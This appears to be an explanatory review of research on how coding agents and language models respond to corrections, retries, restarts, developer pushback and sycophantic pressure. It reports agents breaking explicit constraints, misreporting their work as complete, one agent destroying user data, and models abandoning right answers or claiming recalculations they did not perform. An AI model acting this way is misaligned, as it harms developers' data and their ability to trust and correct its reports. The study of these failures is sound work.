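Making the output more random helped a little. The Llama models had always picked their most likely continuation, so the researchers raised the randomness slightly with each round. The answers became more varied but seldom more correct. Blocking repeated answers worked better. The model wrote 25 answers, a program discarded any the model had already tried, and one of the rest became the next attempt. Scores rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, some of the gain came from eliminating options, which has little to do with using feedback.

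All these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from Xie and colleagues' robot tasks, where Opus 5.5 nearly always succeeded once it had an explanation of the hidden cause of a failure, but Sonnet 5.5 often still failed. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the strongest models now seem to make much better use of good feedback.

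### Copying the call or misreading the error

The six small models in *Feedback That Backfires*, which tended to repeat a failed tool call once it was in their context, might have misunderstood the error, or they might have been copying text in front of them. To separate these explanations, the experiment measured the probability of one fixed failed call in three contexts: before the call appeared, after the call with a neutral reply ("Call recorded."), and after the call with its real error message. If *L* is the natural logarithm of that probability, then

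effect of copying = *L*(call and neutral reply) − *L*(before the call)

effect of the error message = *L*(call and error) − *L*(call and neutral reply)

A positive effect means a repeat became more likely. If the models used error messages as intended, the effect would be strongly negative.

For the smallest model, with 135 million weights, copying added 21.7 to the natural log of the failed call's probability, and the error message added another 2.2. For the largest, with 1.7 billion, copying added 11.7 and the error message 2.2. (An increase of 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The totals are large because a call consists of many tokens, and each became more likely.) The error message may have raised the probability because it mentioned the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, on repairing short programs, the error output pushed models slightly away from the failed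 code, but copying pulled them toward it much more strongly.

This result may well not hold for large models. The models exactly repeated the failed call on 19% of items on average, but their rates varied widely. The three SmolLM2 models repeated it on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, in order of size, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. Copying also weakened with size within each family. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so it is useless as a forecast. The failed calls also came from fixed rules for introducing errors, not from the models' own mistakes. Large models have probably also been trained on many sessions in which an agent changes a call after it fails.

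### Rewording, deleting or blocking the failed call

The same paper compared remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 simulated office tasks.

| What the program did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
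| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repeats. The model always picked its most likely output, so when the program restored the old context, the model wrote the same call again. With random sampling, it would repeat the call less reliably. Deleting the failed attempt worked well for the small code models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, so their second attempts must have differed from their first.

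Neither a shorter error message nor one that named the right argument detectably changed the probability that the agent would repeat the error, and quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat slightly more likely. Replacing the failed call with a description removed most of its effect on repetition. Replacing it with only "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from what the description said.

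Blocking repeated calls nearly ended the repetition but left the success rate unchanged, partly because the model often wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate but had no clear effect on repetition, and 24 tasks are too few to determine why.

### Assumptions that survive later messages

An agent can also repeat an error by building each new attempt on the same false assumption, even if it copies nothing word for word. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast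 they melt.

Performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole request at once. (The paper's introduction instead reports average scores falling from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%.) The models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their early answers. Performance fell even when the conversation had only two turns.

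The simulated user in this experiment added information but did not point out wrong assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticizes the design for this and attributes the losses mainly to the gap between what users write and what models take them to mean. When another component rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear, the models recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and Hayashi's result is therefore better evidence about hints than about plain corrections. A model given the hint "He's trying to get to 60 total" has to notice for itself that its earlier answer no longer fits, while a correction such as "You assumed he needs 20" points out the mistake.

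Announcing a fresh start does not necessarily remove an earlier influence. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) put models under pressure to accept a false answer and then applied a reset. In the cases for which it gives a breakdown, models that had been through the pressure and the reset got 79% to 85% of the questions they had answered correctly in a clean context wrong. The reset evidently left some of the conversation in place, because removing all of it would have restored the clean context.

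### Repairing the wrong problem

Agents working on a command line often get corrections in the form of error messages. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the notes and settled the labels. The error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

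The most common cause was a false premise, which accounted for 30.7% of these errors. In one run, an agent had to create a shared directory. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because `sudo` was not installed. The agent then ran the equivalent of "create the directory and, if that works, use `sudo` to create a group". When it got the same error, it concluded that it had no permission to create the directory. But the second command runs only if the first succeeds, so the error meant that the directory now existed. The agent spent the rest of the run building a substitute in the wrong place.

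This kind of misdiagnosis wastes many steps. Zhao and colleagues classified failed runs by what the agent mostly did after the point from which it never recovered. In 24% of failed runs, the agent knew that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem. These runs took a median of 21 more steps after that point and accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In another 15% of failed runs, the agent kept trying essentially the same approach.

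Successful runs had errors too, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of this difference may reflect easier tasks, where the right response to an error is more obvious. The annotators also knew how each run ended, which could have influenced what they counted as a response.

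"It still doesn't work" is a poor correction for an agent with a false premise, because the agent can accept it and keep the wrong diagnosis. A message such as "You already have permission, and `sudo` is missing" contradicts the premise. None of these runs included a human correction, so the study doesn't show whether such a message would have helped the agents succeed.

### Does starting over work better?

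If the old context keeps an error alive, the obvious remedy is to clear it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes this case with a mathematical model. Suppose a first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀, and each retry with the failure still in context succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

Yang applied this to published results from a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each retry had been as likely to succeed as a first attempt, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The lower figure implies that each retry succeeded only 11% of the time, and Yang attributes the drop in success rate to the failed attempts in the context.

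A serious weakness of the argument is that the tasks left after a first failure are harder than average, so retries would succeed less often even in a clean context. In Yang's own comparison, for example, another agent that started each attempt afresh solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, well below the 86.7% that the same calculation predicts. The close fit to the first agent's results isn't evidence for the argument either, because Yang chose *p*₁ to match the one figure it was then used to reproduce.

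Direct tests of restarting are less encouraging. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, point out that a restart is useful only if a new attempt has a good chance of success. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a monitor stops 90% of the runs that would fail but also 10% of those that would succeed. If a new attempt succeeds with probability *p*, restarting the stopped runs changes the overall success rate by

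0.5 × 0.9 × *p* − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5*p* − 0.05

The success rate rises by 35 points when *p* is 0.8 but falls by 5 points when *p* is 0, although the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

They also tested clearing GPT-5.6 Luna's context on four programming tasks the model had failed before. After three invalid tool calls in a row, the program discarded the conversation, kept the agent's edits, and started a new conversation with the original request and a summary of the changed files. The agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with 1 of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. The tasks may have been too hard for the model. The old edits could also have carried the mistake into the new conversation.

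In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop runs that seemed likely to fail, then started a new agent without the old conversation. They got better results by letting the new agent decide what to do with the old edits. They compared this method with a restart from scratch and with an earlier method in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave the agent written corrections during the run.

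| Model | No intervention | Written corrections during the run | Restart from nothing | Restart with old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 71.8% |

The new agent could inspect, apply or ignore the old edits, which its instructions described as unverified. This added 5.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B, while restarting from scratch added almost nothing because it also discarded runs that would have succeeded. Restarting with the old edits used about 44% more tokens than a single ordinary run. Wang and colleagues didn't give the new agent a written summary of the failed attempt because they had noticed that long summaries made it stick to the old reasoning.

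Written corrections helped the weakest model most and seem to have hurt the strongest. Wang and colleagues think such messages disrupt a capable model's work. Or Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, may no longer have been good enough to correct Qwen3.6-27B. Chance may also have contributed to the loss of 3.2 points, which amounts to 16 of 500 runs (100 tasks with five runs each).

### Putting the correction in the first prompt

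A developer can also open a new session and include the correction in the first request. Unlike simply deleting the failed attempt, this gives the agent information it lacked the first time. The approach is promising, but no published experiment seems to have compared it directly with giving the same correction in the old conversation.

The indirect evidence is favorable. The models Laban and Hayashi tested did much better when they got all the facts at the start than when they got the same facts over several turns. In the robot tasks, knowing why an earlier attempt had failed helped new agents even though their context included a record of that attempt. So, at least for strong models, such a record does not cancel out the benefit of a good explanation.

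For the date function, the developer might open a new session with "Repair the date import. This customer writes the day first. An earlier repair assumed the month came first and failed." This request includes the missing fact and the false assumption but not the failed code. If some of the old edits could be useful, the developer can leave them on a separate branch and describe them as untested, much as Wang and colleagues did. However, the new agent won't have anything correct that the old one worked out, such as how to start the test database, unless the developer includes that too.

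## What happens when developers correct coding agents at work?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the errors or wrote the corrections themselves. Logs of real work show which faults developers object to and what they type in response. The logs are much less informative about whether the corrections work, because developers rarely say that a problem is fixed.

### How often developers push back

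*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves conversations with coding agents alongside the resulting code. A program searches GitHub for public projects that use the tool and downloads their saved sessions. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with more than 229,000 user messages. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

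Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information, points out a misunderstanding or changes direction, as in "you changed the wrong file". In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without explaining what was wrong with it, as in "undo that". In a failure report, the user tells the agent that its work is broken, as in "the tests are failing". In the case of the unrun tests, "That is wrong" would be a rejection, and naming the fault or giving the fix would be a correction. The researchers separately count interruptions, where the user stops the agent mid-task.

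The paper gives conflicting figures for how often developers correct the agent. According to its introduction, users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, which the abstract combines as 50%. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) But a later section gives 39% for pushback alone, and the discussion gives roughly 44% for pushback and interruptions together. These lower figures may be left over from an earlier version. Tang and colleagues, who used the first release, cite it for 41% pushback and 5% interruptions. In the September version, 41% is instead the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code. These developers probably pushed back after two-fifths to half of turns and interrupted about one in twenty.

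The pushback rate includes users who change their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), so it doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes. A small language model sorted the messages, and its labels matched human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Its instructions also favored the pushback label in uncertain cases where the message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken".

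Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only 1.4% of turns, so the developers had to catch most misunderstandings themselves. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Many developers evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code. Feedback also helped most at this stage in the experiment with research agents.

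### Which faults developers object to

Tang and colleagues combined the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with coding agents. This gave them 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each full session and record every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, and each record had to include quotations as evidence. GPT-5.4 often flagged behavior that the developer had accepted, or blamed the agent for something that could not be confirmed from the log. A second pass removed such records, reducing the total from 29,896 episodes to 16,118.

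Two people then checked 200 of the remaining records. Every quotation matched the original session, and 93% of the records described a genuine breakdown. The checkers also read 30 whole sessions and rated how completely the method had captured the breakdowns, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the process on 500 sessions and found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, with similar proportions of most kinds. The labels are less reliable than the identification of episodes. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels for the form of a breakdown 84% of the time, and for its cause 72%.

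Agents most often broke an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.3% of episodes. Some kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one turned a small database change into a full migration. The next most common problem was misreading the developer's intention, which happened in 27.0% of episodes. An episode could have more than one label. In 27.6% of the episodes where an agent misreported its own work, it had also broken a constraint. Typically, it claimed to have met a requirement that it hadn't.

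GPT-5.4 attributed about three-quarters of the constraint violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. In these cases, repeating the rule would add no new information, though it might still make the agent more likely to follow it. This complicates the idea that corrections help mainly by adding information.

In nine in ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Of the 16,118 episodes, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent was setting up logins without passwords and made a change that destroyed existing user data. The developer objected with a string of insults, and the agent then proposed a change that would have deleted the user records again.

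### Why 91.5% is not the success rate of pushback

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.3%) ended in a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5% of these, the agent repaired the fault after the developer pushed back, and in 3.0% it did so unprompted. In the other 5.5%, the developer took over.

Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% followed pushback. The success rate of pushback, meaning the share of pushbacks that led to a repair, is unknown because nobody knows how 14,614 of the 16,118 episodes ended. About 1,376 episodes, or 8.5%, ended in a visible repair after pushback. The success rate would be 8.5% if the agent repaired none of the unresolved episodes and 99% if it repaired all of them.

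The true rate is probably well above the minimum, because developers usually move on to the next request without mentioning that a problem was fixed, but have a reason to complain again if it wasn't. The logs can't narrow the range much further.

The 91.5% figure also overstates how much agents depend on being told about their errors, because Tang and colleagues recorded an episode only if the developer had objected. The data exclude errors that agents noticed and fixed before the developer complained.

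### Do the same problems come back?

If a session contained a breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of containing one too, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The gap could mean that corrections don't carry over, but it could also arise because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more readily. The figures count any breakdown in the next session, even one unrelated to the first.

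Tang and colleagues also checked whether particular kinds of breakdown recurred in pairs of neighboring sessions that both had breakdowns. After a session with errors in running commands, the next session was 4.1 times as likely to have them as second sessions were overall. For faulty code, the figure was 1.6. In one example, an agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell, a command-line program, did not accept. The agent ran the commands separately once the developer reported the error, but a new session would start without that lesson unless someone had turned it into a lasting rule.

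Breakdowns per user message fell by about 0.008 a month between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents probably explain some of the decline, but command-line sessions, which averaged 0.051 breakdowns per message compared with 0.132 in code editors, also made up more of the later data. That shift would lower the overall average even if no agent had improved.

Over time, faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share of the problems, while broken constraints and false reports made up a larger share. The rise in broken constraints was statistically significant both in code editors and on the command line. The rise in false reports was significant only when data from both were combined, so it may partly reflect the move to the command line, where false reports are more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can check, more than following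 a developer's constraints, which is harder to score.

### Simulated developers with gradual demands

Several teams have built simulated users to play the developer, because a real developer can't go back and correct a second agent from the same starting point.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converted 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks into conversations with a simulated user. The user knew all the requirements but began with a vague request. It then inspected each version of the agent's code, criticized it and added requirements one at a time. The researchers modeled its manner on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and makes precise demands about how to reach it. They scored the final code by the original benchmark's criteria.

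The strongest models solved about half as many tasks when the request came in parts as when they got it all at once. The share of tasks solved fell from 50.7% to 26.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 48.0% to 24.7% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also took 3.2 times as many steps, and GPT-5.5 took 3.9 times as many.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, which gave its requirements much more readily, and the comparison makes it less clear that criticism and gradual demands confuse agents. The table compares the two kinds of user. Opus 4.7 played both, so the figures for the nitpicker differ slightly from the averages above.

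| Agent | Whole request at once | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two strongest models, most of the drop occurred even with the neutral user. The nitpicker's extra demands lowered success by another 4 to 7 points, or three to five tasks out of 75, which could be chance. One possible cause of the larger drop, the one with the neutral user, is that the simulated users left out details the scoring required. GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of 287 failed runs, and about 12% of the labels were for requirements the user had never mentioned.

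Agents caused many of the other failures. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent had forgotten. Roughly another third were for technical mistakes in implementing a requirement that the agent had understood.

The simulated user's messages did help models cover more of the task's goals. Most models' first code covered fewer goals than their plans had, but coverage rose as the user pointed out what was missing. Average coverage eventually passed 90% for the three Claude and GPT models. The messages contained both corrections and new requirements, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no comparison group in which the user knew about a fault but said nothing.

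### Do better agents need fewer corrections?

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *SWE-Together* from 109 of 11,260 recorded real sessions, keeping those whose code they could restore and whose outcome they could check. A simulated user has a description of what the original developer wanted and when they stepped in, and either stays silent or sends a message after each of the agent's turns.

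The researchers counted how much correcting each agent needed:

correction score = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints of doubt

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and had an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, solved 40% and scored 2.17. Across all seven, success rate and correction score had a correlation of −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

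Wu and colleagues' results support the common-sense view that better agents make fewer mistakes for users to correct. Weak agents get more corrections because their work contains more faults, so the results don't show that corrections are useless for weak agents or work better for strong ones. To measure the effect of the corrections, the researchers would have had to run the same agents on the same tasks without corrections.

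### How faithful are the simulated users?

Wu and colleagues tested their simulated developer by showing four judges pairs of conversations, one with a real developer and the other with the simulated developer. The judges picked the simulated developer as the real one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used stricter tests on 89 recorded sessions. In one, each simulated user saw a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next message. A language model then scored how closely that message matched the real developer's in content and style, on a scale from 0 to 100. SWE-Together's simulated user scored 51.3 and SWE-INTERACT's scored 35.0. The paper's own simulated user, which keeps track of what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what would prompt each request, scored 53.2. Even the best simulated user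 was therefore only moderately close to the real person. SWE-INTERACT's user was also at a disadvantage because it was not designed to imitate a particular developer.

A more important test is whether a simulated user objects to the right things when an agent behaves differently from the recorded one. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored each replay by

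share of goals met × (real developer's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The message counts exclude the opening request. If an agent met 80% of the goals, and the real developer had sent three messages but the simulated one sent seven, the score would be 80% × 4/8, or 40%. The agent that avoided the bad actions should need fewer corrections and so score higher.

The better-behaved agent won 66.3% of the comparisons with Kim and colleagues' own simulated user. It won 55.6% with SWE-Together's simulated user and 50.6% with SWE-INTERACT's, and neither result differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning agent, so an independent repeat would be useful.

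In 96.1% of the replays with SWE-Together's simulated user, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real developer had stepped in, so SWE-Together's count of corrections is probably too low. SWE-INTERACT's simulated user asked for extra work that the real developer hadn't requested in 70.2% of its replays, so it may demand more of the agent than real developers would.

In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own coding sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. A few said their simulated selves kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. Simulated users now seem good enough for rough comparisons of agents, but they are not yet reliable evidence of how a particular person would correct an agent.

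### Automatic corrections at Meta

A program can also correct an agent without involving the developer. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent. While the agent works, a second model regularly checks its log for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated failures to use a tool properly. When it finds one of these, it adds a message, which the developer doesn't see, to the agent's context.

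In one case, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code by hand instead. The message pointed out the deviation and specified the right tool and settings. The agent then ran the tool and finished the review. Before the system was in use, Nanda and colleagues found at least one of the three kinds of trouble in about 29% of roughly 42,800 runs.

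In one study, agents recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 runs with a single automatic message. The rate was 94.3% for loops, 91.6% for tool failures and 87.8% for departures from instructions. A language model judged each case by reading the 15 steps after the message, and counted a recovery if the agent stopped the specific misbehavior and made clear progress.

The 90.9% figure probably overstates the effect of the messages. An agent that keeps misbehaving gets another message, so the runs with only one message are partly those in which one was enough. Among runs with several messages, the recovery rate was about 80%. In a manual check of a few dozen cases, only about 86% of the recoveries the judge identified were genuine, which would lower the 90.9% to about 78% if the judge missed no genuine recoveries. The rate also has no baseline for comparison.

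Nanda and colleagues also ran an experiment that provides better evidence because it has a baseline. For 15 days they split the company's live traffic in half and switched the system on for only one half. Tool failures, the amount of text generated per session and interventions by engineers all fell significantly in that half. The experiment shows that a system of detection and automatic correction can reduce the work of supervising an agent, but not which part of a message helped, or whether "check what you are doing" would have worked as well.

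These results look more favorable than those of the earlier experiment, in which written corrections during a run helped a weak model but seemed to hurt a strong one. The different kinds of faults may explain this. A loop or a wrong tool setting is easy to recognize from the log, and the message can state exactly what to do. A mistaken approach to a programming problem is harder for another model to diagnose.

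### Corrections that leave no trace

Developers often correct an agent by changing its code without telling it. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the lines agents wrote reached the developers' saved code. Developers left out about 30%, and the conversation may not show this. Logs therefore undercount the faults that are easiest to fix by hand. Tang and colleagues make the same point about small coding errors. Broken constraints are harder to fix without complaining, so they may be overrepresented in the logs and make up less than 38.3% of all faults.

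It is also unclear how agents respond when developers edit the code without telling them. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests a related situation by changing the code while an agent is working, in ways that conflict with the task, but it notifies the agent that the user made each change.

SWE-chat also leaves out abandoned sessions, because Entire never saves a session with the project's code if the developer gives up and discards everything. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimated that the average would drop to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero. The missing sessions probably include many in which corrections failed repeatedly, so leaving them out would make corrections look more effective than they are.

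Even complete logs couldn't show which wording caused a repair, because developers choose their feedback to suit the situation. Someone who types "still broken" may be facing a problem that nobody understands, so the repair may fail because the problem is hard rather than because the feedback is vague. The logs also lack comparable cases in which the agent got no feedback.

Researchers can avoid this problem by replaying a run from the same point with different messages. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) used replays to test messages that corrected false claims in coding agents' reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 made the specific fix in every replay, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2 made it in 77.0% of replays and Qwen3.6 in 87.2%. The fixes changed a median of 13 lines in code changes that had originally run to 101 lines.

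But making the fix often did not complete the task. In each of 47 runs, one message corrected all of the agent's key false claims. The revised code passed more tests in 19 of those runs and solved the task in 10. The agent had introduced some of the remaining faults while editing the code, even where its reasoning was right, so correcting the reasoning did not remove them.

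## When does feedback change the wrong thing?

In most experiments so far, the correction was right, but real developers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent ran the tests, but the developer overlooks the command in a long log and types, "You never ran the tests." The agent should point to the line in the log, but it might instead apologize and withdraw its true report that it ran them. Feedback can also change the wrong thing when the developer is right, if the agent changes how it describes its work but not how it does the work.

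### Giving way to a mistaken correction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user thinks or wants at the expense of accuracy. It can lead a model to give up a right answer when a user disputes it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this regressive sycophancy, and calls a change from wrong to right under the same pressure progressive sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the progressive kind as "not clearly an error", so a count of how often a model changes its answer mixes failures with successes.

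*Not One Belief* (2026), a paper on how models respond to challenges, summarizes the early research, which mostly looked for failures. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with model size and with training on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to raters who preferred answers that agreed with them. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of the answers.

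Leading models have since become much harder to mislead in this way. *PARROT* (2025) gave 22 models a false answer in an authoritative tone. GPT-5 followed it 4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 11%. But a model that never changed its answer would score a perfect 0% and would be impossible to correct. To find out whether a model resists only false corrections, researchers also have to challenge its wrong answers.

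### When challenges do more harm than good

Zhang's formula for unaided review also applies when a user challenges an agent's answers. If *q* is the share of challenged answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the agent corrects and *h* the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *q*) × *c* − *q* × *h*.

Suppose a developer challenges every answer from an agent that is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), and the challenges repair half of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.5) but spoil 15% of the right ones (*h* = 0.15). Accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.15 = −0.02, a fall of 2 percentage points. The agent is more than three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. To break even, *c* has to be *q*/(1 − *q*) times *h*, which is 4 times here and 19 times for an agent that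 is right 95% of the time. As agents improve, challenging every answer becomes a worse idea unless *h* also falls quickly.

A developer who reads the log before disputing a report changes *q*. If only one in ten of the reports she disputes is true, the same agent gains 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.435 on those reports. Checking the log first can therefore matter more than how she words the complaint.

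### How often models give way in each direction

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change in four small open models. When a model's answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

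| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Corrected after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B used the notes nearly as well as the other models but gave way to empty pressure far less often. So even a model this small can resist such pressure fairly well and still accept correction. The first two columns come from different messages, though, so they don't give *h* and *c* for the same kind of challenge.

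Two experiments did use the same kind of message to push models toward both right and wrong answers, but the messages came from simulated peers instead of a user. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six peers, without reasons. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed with one another. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

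The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the group that disagreed, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already the most common one. This would have lowered the 15.6% and raised the 32.7%. Without that comparison, the gap is between 62.9% and 51.5%. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

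Among the individual models, Qwen2.5-7B followed the peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, abandoning 18.4% of the right ones and correcting 5.0% of the wrong ones. Neither model showed much ability to tell good corrections from bad. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, also tested seven widely used assistants with right and wrong suggestions, and found that a model's willingness to change its answer does not mean it can tell which suggestions are right.

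Whether the model can check the answer may matter more. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters against unanimous groups of peers. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers against wrong peers and accepted 59.6% of the corrections from right peers. On short factual questions, where there is nothing to work out, they kept only 17.8% of their right answers and accepted 94.3% of the corrections. The models had answered 9.4% of those factual questions correctly on their own, so relying on peers was often sensible, but they relied on wrong peers almost as readily as on right ones.

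People, too, often abandon a correct judgment when everyone else in the group contradicts it, as Solomon Asch found in the 1951 experiments that Hussain and Nielbo took as their starting point. For both people and models, the group's agreement could be evidence about the answer as well as pressure to conform.

### Recalculating or just agreeing

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested what leading models do when a user disputes an answer. Each test replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked for the answer again. A matched test without the pushback served as the baseline.

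Six models solved arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, by 65 percentage points after a mild challenge and by 51 after the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently. This was because it redid the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite kinds of pushback. Of the replies with such work, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer.

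When the user stated the other answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. It changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation. In one transcript, Haiku announced that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong number. A developer reading only that reply might well think the correction had worked.

How much a model gives way also depends on how the user disagrees. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite view, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no view. For Haiku, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how ten models ranked under one kind of pushback and how they ranked under the other. Insults swayed the models less than polite challenges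 did. This fits the expectation that blame without information has little effect, but moral questions have no agreed answers, so it is unclear whether the changes were improvements.

Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, so these results may overstate how often the same models give way when they can reason more. The results are still relevant to tools that turn reasoning off to save time or money.

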